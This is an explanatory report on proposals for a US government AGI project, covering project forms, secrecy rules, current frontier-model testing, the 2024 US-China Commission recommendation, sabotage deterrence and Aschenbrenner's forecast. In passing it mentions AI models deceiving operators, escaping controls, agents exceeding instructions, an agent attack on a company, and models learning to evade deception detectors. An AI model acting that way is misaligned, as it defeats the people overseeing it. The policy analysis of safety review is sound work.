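# Safety review and outside scrutiny in proposals for a national AGI project

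## What a national AGI project is, and who reviews frontier AI today

A national AGI project is a programme in which a government directs, funds or owns the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive work. At the end of 2026, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable American models. Since 2023, commissions, researchers and commentators have proposed that the state take over some or all of that work. Some also plan for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks. Two recurring reasons are that a rival state, usually China, might develop the technology first, and that private companies might fail to protect it from spies.

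The usual model for a national AGI project is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that ran from 1942 to 1946 and built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes how common the comparison has become in Washington. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The phrase doesn't specify how the project would be organised, and a government could set one up in at least four ways.

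### The forms a project could take

Under direct government operation, a federal agency owns the computers, employs the researchers and decides what to train. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes a version of this arrangement and sketches a legal route to it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts for the national defence. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so a government that claimed those chips for its own project could in effect stop everyone else from training one. The paper presents this as a possible use of the Act, and notes that it would have much the same effect as nationalisation without transferring ownership.

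Under a defence-style contract, a company does the work and keeps its staff and shareholders, while the government pays and sets the specification and security rules. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on such contracts. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. Anyone who asks for "a Manhattan Project" may therefore be asking for contractors under Army command rather than a government laboratory staffed by civil servants.

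A public-private partnership is looser. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2026), an opinion piece, treats a second Manhattan Project as unfeasible given the administration's view of the government's role in the economy. It instead recommends the model of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme that sped up the development and manufacture of COVID-19 vaccines, with the government as a security partner to the AI companies. An essay in the Hamiltonian Journal also proposes a partnership, built on the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that joins the national laboratories' computers and data into a platform for scientific research. The essay argues that the programme has no means of bringing in the private sector's capacity to scale up AI. Under Warp Speed, the Food and Drug Administration, a standing regulator, still had to authorise each vaccine,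 and its expert advisers discussed the trial data in public. The United States has no regulator of that kind for frontier AI, a difference in safety review that those who make the Warp Speed comparison do not always address.

Public ownership means that the state acquires the companies or their assets. The essay *Soft Nationalization* calls this "total nationalization" and contrasts it with soft nationalisation, in which the government steadily increases its control over AI companies through policy measures but leaves them privately owned. The essay presents soft nationalisation as a forecast of American behaviour and states that it does not advocate it. Ownership by itself does little to determine how safety is reviewed, since a state-owned company could publish its test results and admit outside auditors, or do neither.

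### Secrecy and security

Every one of these forms would probably bring in the government's security rules, and those rules decide who can check the work.

Classification is the legal marking of government information as secret. The United States uses three main levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), based on how much damage disclosure could do. Disclosing classified information without permission can be a crime. A document that draws on classified information is normally classified too, so an assessor who writes a report from classified test results normally needs official permission to publish it.

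A security clearance is an official finding that a person may receive classified information. It follows an investigation of the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and with few exceptions only US citizens can get one. Candidates cannot apply on their own; an agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person still sees only what the job requires, as judged by the people who hold the information. A special access programme adds tighter limits on access and reporting. An academic with a Top Secret clearance could therefore still have no access to an AGI project.

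A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room or building approved for the most closely held intelligence. Visitors leave their phones outside and cannot take their notes with them when they leave. An air gap is the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks. It makes remote attack much harder, though malicious software can still cross on a portable drive. It also prevents testers from sending a model questions over the internet, which is the usual way to test commercial models.

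Many of these measures would protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it. A thief would still need chips to run the copy, but could retrain it to remove its safeguards. Some of the most informative safety tests also need close access to the weights, such as retraining a model to find out what it could do without safeguards, or studying its internal computations. A security officer would therefore see an evaluator who can do this work as one more person who might leak the weights.

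### Who checks private models at the end of 2026

The developer's staff first test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it behaves deceptively or escapes its controls. They compare the results with thresholds the company set for itself, and executives decide whether to release the model. The company then usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model, the tests and the main results, sometimes with findings from outside testers. The company chooses what to include in the card, and it may never publish one for a model it uses only internally.

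That gap matters because companies increasingly use unreleased models to do AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues found in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies don't have to disclose the vast majority of the information outsiders would need to follow this automation, such as how far each company has got and which incidents it has had.

The main federal tester is a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead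 of "artificial intelligence", which is consistent with the latest name change.

The centre tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that both agreements continue on renegotiated terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision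 for public transparency about the testing.

The centre also has limited capacity. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head, and during 2026 it stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. It still issues general guidance. In October it joined two security agencies in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the recommended measures include using independent external auditors.

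The federal government also reviews models through its intelligence agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The process covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could complete it without anyone in government checking whether it deceives its operators.

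Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also tests American models, before and after release, and publishes some of its results. It too depends on the companies' consent, as do private evaluators. METR, a non-profit group in California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own, and in August 2026 it published an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI has promised METR, Apollo and two other organisations deeper access inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

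The companies have promised more since September 2026, when six of them signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they accepted dates for two steps on 3 December. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by the end of January 2027. It is too early to know what the auditors will be able to see. AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

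Binding law covers less, and Congress has passed no general requirement for safety testing. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states legislating without one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. They must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. The European Union's AI Act goes further for the most capable models sold there, requiring developers to evaluate them and allowing the European Commission to run its own evaluations. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

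Two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would apply to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would require a confidential summary of the risks from internal use and a report of any critical incident within 72 hours. One sponsor was still rewriting the bill at the start of December and wanted to add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

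### How the Manhattan Project was reviewed

Most members of Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for. The War Department hid the cost in broad military appropriations. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few House leaders about the bomb in February 1944 and a few senators that June, and they got the money approved without debate. When a Senate committee under Harry Truman began asking about the plants in 1943, Stimson asked him to stop, and Truman agreed. He got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. Scientists who were let into the secret did review the project. A National Academy of Sciences committee judged in 1941, before the Army took charge, that a bomb was feasible. In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, had a committee under the chemical engineer Warren Lewis compare the methods of making bomb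 material. Three of its members came from DuPont, the company in line to build the plutonium plant. Another committee under Lewis examined the plans for Los Alamos in 1943. These reviewers mostly asked whether the bomb would work and how to build it sooner. The project's own physicists handled the gravest safety question, whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded from their calculations that it could not.

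### Six questions for any proposal

A plan can promise "oversight" and mean anything from a manager's safety team to a public inquiry. Six questions separate the possibilities.

1. Who may see the system and the evidence? Access to a finished model allows an evaluator to find a dangerous ability, but hardly to show that none exists. For that the evaluator also needs training records, incident logs and the developer's own test results.

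2. What clearance do they need? The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should check the government's classified standards for AI. They have secure buildings and suitable staff already, and take no money from the developers. In a project run by the Defense Department that last advantage would shrink, because the department that pays several of these centres would also be the developer.

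3. Are they independent of management? It matters who appoints the reviewers, who pays them and who can dismiss them. Private evaluators do not pass this test fully today, since, as AP observes, the companies can limit their access and dispense with their services. The government's own process has a related weakness: the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and judges which models meet it, with no outside validation.

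4. Can they stop work? Advice and a veto are different powers, and a veto over release does nothing about a model already running inside the laboratory. Neither CAISSI nor METR can order a halt. The executive branch has shown that it can sometimes intervene: the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, a step quite separate from the voluntary process.

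5. To whom do they report? Two former officials told AP, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that inconvenient findings could disappear on the way up. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The same choice would face any project whose safety office answered only to the president, with the difference that the president would then own the results.

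6. What does the public get to read? Secrecy can cover the rules of a review as well as its findings. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and did not release the text, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported, so outsiders could not compare the tests with the standard they were supposed to meet.

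## The US-China Commission's 2024 recommendation

The first widely read proposals for a closed AGI facility presented safety as its purpose. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, described "the Island" in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. It would be legal to try to build AGI only inside a single air-gapped facility with the best security available, and nothing could leave for commercial use until it was provably safe. Hogarth compared it to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments run jointly and without a profit motive.

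This is the strictest safety test in any of the early plans, and it may be impossible to pass. Researchers had no way of proving a large neural network safe in 2023 and still have none, so the Island might never have released anything. Hogarth also did not say who would judge the proof. Two months later, the British government put him in charge of the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which has no power to stop a release.

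Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, gave outsiders more of a role. In *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, published by Politico in May 2023, he proposed that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose their plans to the government in confidence and agree on common safety rules. The government would build its own air-gapped data centres, where the companies would have to train and test any model that posed a safety risk. Academics and other outside scientists would get public testbeds for studying the inner workings of large models. Clearance rules would start to matter if the same scientist moved between the data centres and the testbeds, but Hammond did not work out how that might happen.

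By the summer of 2024, the emphasis had moved from safety to military strength. In July, the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, had drafted an executive order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and immediately review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". The draft appeared a month after Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast a government AGI project in a widely read series of essays. Under the draft, "industry-led" agencies would evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. But evaluators who answer to the industry are hardly independent of it, and the draft's main purpose was to build faster. The America First Policy Institute, a group of former Trump officials linked to the draft, said it was not the institute's official position. Trump's first AI order after he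 took office, in January 2025, called for an action plan and launched no Manhattan Projects.

### What the Commission asked for

In November 2024, Congress received the same comparison from one of its own advisory bodies, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created the USCC in 2000 to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. Party leaders in the two chambers appoint its 12 members. In ChinaTalk's interview *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Michael Kuiken explains that the USCC usually holds six hearings a year, each chaired jointly by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes a report with recommendations. It has no power to spend money or regulate anyone.

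USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024), dated 19 November, contains 32 recommendations. The AGI programme comes first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. All 12 members voted for the report, which gave the idea more official weight than any essay could, although they voted on the whole document and not on each item.

In the first clause, the commission recommends that Congress "establish and fund" a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. "Racing" defines success as reaching AGI before a rival. "Acquiring" is the ordinary word for military procurement and leaves open whether the government would build the system, buy it or pay for access to it, so it is unclear who would own the model weights. The commissioners didn't specify a budget, a deadline, a site or an agency to run the work.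 They also didn't make safety a condition of success, so on a literal reading the programme would meet its goal even if nobody could control the AGI it produced.

The definition of that goal is also inconsistent. The commissioners described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first description could fit a machine that only equals people, while the second is close to superintelligence. The two could call for very different precautions, so a programme director would need to know which one Congress was funding.

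The next clause would have Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". This resembles the defence-style contract more than a government laboratory. An agency can usually commit only the money Congress has given it so far. A multiyear contract lets it agree to several years of purchases, normally up to five, though the agency may owe the supplier a cancellation payment if funding later stops. That assurance is very valuable to a company deciding whether to build a data centre that costs tens of billions of dollars.

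Broad multiyear contracting authority might also weaken oversight. Congress ordinarily has to pass legislation approving each of the Pentagon's largest multiyear contracts, and a broad grant of authority might give up that check in advance. Cancellation payments would also make the programme more expensive to stop once it was running. However, contracts are a convenient way to impose safety requirements. An agency could make payment depend on tests, incident reports and access for outside evaluators, and a company that wanted the money would have to accept. The commissioners suggested none of these conditions.

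### What a DX rating does

The last clause would have Congress direct the secretary of defence to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act that determines which orders a supplier must fill first. The Commerce Department administers the system and lets the Pentagon and some other agencies use it.

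Almost all commercial orders are unrated. An order rated "DO" goes ahead of unrated orders, and one rated "DX" goes ahead of both. A supplier that normally sells the item must, with limited exceptions, accept a rated order, and must reschedule other customers' orders if that is the only way to deliver on time. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so that priority for a finished server reaches the makers of its chips, cables and cooling equipment. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defence can approve a DX rating, and they reserve it for a few programmes of the highest national urgency, such as the armoured trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq in 2007 to protect troops from roadside bombs.

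A DX rating moves the holder's orders to the front of the queue, but the customer still pays for them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the rating as giving AI programmes top funding and resources. That is right about resources, but the rating provides no funding.

The effect on AI could be large, because the leading companies compete for the same chips, transformers and gas turbines. If the Pentagon placed a DX order with Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, other AI companies would have to wait for their chips. But the order's reach would be limited, because the Taiwanese company TSMC made nearly all the most advanced chips in 2024, and the American rules do not bind a manufacturer in Taiwan.

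None of this covers what happens to a model after training. A rated order requires a supplier to deliver hardware but doesn't require anyone to test the system that runs on it.

### What the report contains about safety

The recommendation opens a long chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter's section on AI runs to about 26 pages and covers chips, cloud computing, models, data, researchers and military uses. It contains no plan for testing the models that the proposed programme would produce, no rules on classification or clearances, and no discussion of how the government would keep control of an AGI. It doesn't provide for an independent reviewer or other outside evaluators, but it doesn't exclude them either.

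The commission's report discusses safety mostly in terms of what China does or fails to do. It notes that China attended the British AI safety summit in November 2023 and met American officials in Geneva in May 2024, but declined to support a US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The report also covers the dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Supporters say that openness helps outsiders assess bias and security risks, while opponents say that closed models make abuse easier to prevent. For the commissioners, the key distinction was that Chinese companies can build on open American models. They also listed reasons for Chinese leaders to distrust AI advice in battle, such as thin training data and the danger of hasty decisions in a crisis, but did not ask whether an American project would have similar problems.

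The section describes compulsory testing before release only in China. Developers there must pass a government security review and prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to check that a model gives "safe" answers. They also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. USCC reasonably presents this system as censorship that may hold Chinese models back, but the section gives no example of a safety test that a democracy might want.

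The commissioners asked for no reports to anyone on the AGI programme, although they included oversight elsewhere in the same list of ten recommendations. They asked for prior approval and "ongoing oversight" of Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies, and they wanted the Commerce Department to tell the relevant committees of Congress within 30 days when it licensed exports to blacklisted firms. One explanation is that such a short recommendation leaves the details to whoever drafts the bill, and existing statutes would attach some oversight to any programme Congress funded. However, the recommendation was detailed enough to specify the DX rating.

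### Was China racing?

The case for a race depends partly on whether another country is also racing. The chapter has plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead in AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan in 2017 to do so by 2030. By one estimate the state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, and about 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models by June 2024. In a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI, and more than half of those were for autonomous vehicles or for intelligence and surveillance.

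However, USCC found that the United States was ahead on the most capable models. Engineers and other insiders estimated in early 2024 that China was a year or more behind, and the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba estimated two years. InformationWeek's *The New Cold War* quotes a passage in which the report also warned that the gap between the two countries' leading models was "quickly closing". That is a reason to worry about the American lead, but it is not evidence that Beijing had a programme to build AGI, and the report's AI section provides no such evidence.

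The journalist Garrison Lovely made this his main objection on the day the report came out. The commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but Lovely found AGI mentioned only in the passages that recommended an American programme. He read the 2017 plan as an ordinary industrial policy whose target for the size of the AI industry in 2030 was not far from market forecasts. He compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in nuclear missiles. He also listed technical mistakes. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model".

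The mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the draft, but they don't affect the strategic argument. A plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, whichever way one reads it. Lovely's stronger point was that a commission asking for a wartime effort should have shown its evidence, and he seems right about that. He did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. The commission could have cited Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who had said in interviews that his aim was AGI, although one start-up's ambition is very different from a state programme.

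The commissioners may have known more than they published. According to the USCC, they received both classified and public briefings on China in general, and put what they learned either in the open report or, "as appropriate, in a classified annex". If the case for an AGI race was in the annex, only readers with security clearances could judge it.

The commissioners defended the proposal mainly by stressing the value of being first. Tong, in the Reuters report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, cited Helberg's argument that, historically, countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Helberg was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. Kuiken told the hearing on the report that if China got there first, the United States would be at "a perpetual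 strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Robin Cleveland*, spoke more broadly of AI, chips, quantum technology and biotechnology as fields that would define economic opportunity and security power. Tong also noted that the Commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy.

Kuiken's argument is better than Helberg's claim because it doesn't depend on China already racing. If AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, even a modest chance of a Chinese programme might justify a large American one. But the argument assumes that the first owner can control the system. A country that reached AGI first and lost control of it would have gained nothing over its rival. This is the strongest reason for a supporter of the race to want safety review inside the programme,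 and neither commissioner mentions it in his reported defence.

### The threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who share the Commission's worry about China, raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence could not stay secret and would provoke the rivals it was meant to defeat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied training data and had military contracts.

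The argument about secrecy is that a national AGI project would be hard to hide. Training frontier models takes enormous data centres, and satellites can detect their construction, power supply and waste heat. It also takes a large technical workforce, much of it foreign-born, and foreign intelligence services are already interested in the companies that employ these workers. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos even though the original Manhattan Project was far easier to hide.

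Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reasoned that a rival that knows about the project is better off interfering before it finishes, because the United States might either succeed and dominate the rival permanently or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The rival could start with spying, go on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs, and in the extreme case bomb power stations or data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they thought something like it already existed. In their view, a government that announces a race assumes that its rivals will not interfere.

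Critics doubted that sabotage would be so dependable. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence because a missile launch is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence may offer no clear moment when a rival knows it must act. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states can't see enough of each other's programmes and that an attack might only delay them. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has worked before without perfectly clear red lines.

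A supporter of the Commission could add that the objection also applies to private projects. OpenAI's and Google's data centres are just as visible, and a Chinese leader who feared American superintelligence would have reason to attack them too. But an official programme "dedicated to racing" would remove any doubt about American intentions and turn a company's product into a state's strategic weapon. So the objection probably counts more against how the Commission framed its programme than against government involvement itself.

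The dispute matters for safety review because the threat of sabotage gives a project reasons both to restrict access and to share its safety work. Security officers would respond to the threat by admitting fewer people, including outside evaluators. But if a rival partly fears that the Americans will lose control, hiding the project's safety work would not reassure it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favoured some transparency between rivals for this reason, and suggested that AI-assisted inspections might one day check a facility without revealing its secrets. Such inspections could give Chinese inspectors information about an American project that is withheld from American academics.

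### The nuclear comparison itself

Gibbons, writing in September 2026, criticizes the analogy that the Commission borrowed. She thinks analysts have neglected three parts of it: who has command, how nuclear safety compares with AI safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. A nuclear weapon does its damage directly and immediately when a leader orders its use, whereas much of the harm from AI would come later, when other people use a released model to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. She cites two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a capability that anyone can use and improve. She wants to create "space and time" for the government to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race would reduce both.

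Secrecy was a sensible main defence for the bomb because the chief danger was that an enemy would learn how to make one. Model weights also need protection from theft, but an AI system can do harm through its own behaviour even if nobody steals it. Protection against theft won't reveal that danger, so a review has to cover the system's behaviour as well.

Gibbons does find the comparison useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable with sole authority. If a government took over AGI development, the decision would move from a chief executive to a president. Giving it to an elected official would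 be a real gain, but one person could still decide alone unless the law required somebody else's consent.

### What became of the recommendation

Congress has neither established nor funded the programme, and no DX rating for AI equipment appears to have followed. The nearest step was a small provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which required the Pentagon to form a committee to study where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading and how to govern its military use.

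AI headed the Commission's recommendations in 2024, but the Commission moved on to other priorities in 2025. ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that the 2025 list began with a new federal body for economic statecraft. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* describes this body as a merger of the offices that run export controls and sanctions. The large technology programme recommended that year was for quantum computing. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commissioners wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy.

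The Commission has kept its definition of AGI, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff working paper from March, repeats it. The paper's main argument, however, is that China is gaining ground by spreading cheap open models through its factories and collecting the data they generate, and that limits on training chips may not prevent this. That is much closer to Lovely's picture of an industrial strategy than to Helberg's race for AGI, although a country could pursue both.

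USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights. Kuiken, who defended the AGI programme in 2024, is now the Commission's vice chair. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counts 30 recommendations and lists AI, chips and data security as the main themes. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, covers the Chinese military's efforts to get Nvidia chips and Chinese companies' remote use of them through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The article mentions no renewed call for a Manhattan Project, but it reports the Commission's judgement that the American lead in computing power remains significant, mainly because of export restrictions.

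## Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government takeover

In June 2024, five months before the Commission asked for a race to AGI, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would end up running an AGI project. He made the prediction in *IV. The Project*, part of his book-length essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner had spent about a year on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him for a leak, which by his account was a document on safety and security that he had shown to three outside researchers. He then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as he wrote in a biography for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, later developed the same idea of a government project in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025).

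### What he predicts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials in Washington would grow alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system hacked critical infrastructure or helped a novice make a biological weapon, or after they discovered Chinese spies in the leading laboratories. Congress would then provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, the leading companies would merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. By 2028 or 2029 their AI systems would be doing AI research and improving very fast, a process he calls an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence would follow by 2030.

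Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", but he also makes several recommendations. He calls the project the only sane option. He wants the government to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, to leave time to secure the laboratories and brief officials. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that the government will step in depends on how officials react to AI. His recommendation that it do so depends instead on a government project being safer than private development. He is much less sure of that, and writes that he isn't confident a government project would be competent, only that the private alternative looks worse.

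### The state and the companies

He expects a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the owners of the big data centres, modelled on the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would join more or less voluntarily. He does not expect the armed forces to employ the researchers, though he says they might. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview from the same month, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the government might also use the Defense Production Act to claim all the companies' computing power. He points out that a joint venture would be unusually private for such a dangerous technology, since American companies may make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. Once the danger had passed, the companies would sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner.

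Aschenbrenner forecasts a defence-style contract combined with a merger of the AI companies. While several companies compete, one can test another's claims, and a researcher who objects to an employer's safety practices can move to a rival. A single national project would remove both checks, and Aschenbrenner does not discuss this loss.

### Security for people, data centres and ideas

In the security chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wants to protect both the model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the research ideas that make training work better. He estimates that these secrets could soon provide as much benefit as 10 to 100 times more computing power. Researchers carry them in their heads, and he argues that they need protection years before the weights do, because the companies are already working out the methods that will produce AGI. By his account, thousands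 of people had access to the most important secrets in 2024 with almost no background checks, although only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

His list of what would keep out a determined foreign state includes:

- security clearances and extreme vetting for staff, with regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave;
- SCIFs as the workplace for all researchers, with strict limits on what each group can learn about the others' work;
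- air-gapped data centres as well guarded as the most secure military bases, including those that only run finished models, because they hold copies of the weights too;
- approval by several people before any code runs, close inspection of the hardware supply chain, and continual attempts by the NSA or a similar agency to break in.

Aschenbrenner thinks only a government can keep the weights secure, because it can subject employees to intense vetting, imprison people who leak, and draw on its intelligence agencies. He cites a security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme if it made the theft its top priority. In the expert's view, only something like a government project would bring the chance below 10%. This is one anonymous estimate, and Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's own record is imperfect. His examples of successful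 spying include the theft of 22 million American security clearance files. But the security gap he describes is real. The online essay *Implications of the AI Security Gap* makes the same judgement, citing *Situational Awareness* among its sources, and adds that closing the gap would slow safety research a lot.

Aschenbrenner answers the complaint about speed by arguing that a country is better off working at 90% of its former pace and keeping its discoveries than working at full pace and losing them all. This is persuasive about the race with China, but it doesn't help safety researchers outside the project. Some of his own safety measures would also be hard for them to check. For instance, he wants developers to avoid training a model against the tools that detect its deception, because the model might learn to evade them. An evaluator could confirm that a project had followed this rule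 only by knowing how it trained the model, and Aschenbrenner would restrict that knowledge to a few dozen people.

Aschenbrenner's favourite example of useful secrecy comes from the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. In 1941 a German physicist measured graphite wrongly and had no American figure to check the result against, and the German programme turned to heavy water. Historians dispute how much the mistake mattered, but it went uncorrected because nobody outside the programme pointed it out. An American project cut off from other scientists would run the same risk with its safety measurements.

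### Would a government project be safer?

Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons and asks who should command it. He argues that a chief executive with such a system might be able to overthrow the government, and that an unvetted employee might misuse it unnoticed. Governments have long experience of controlling dangerous weapons, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within a week.

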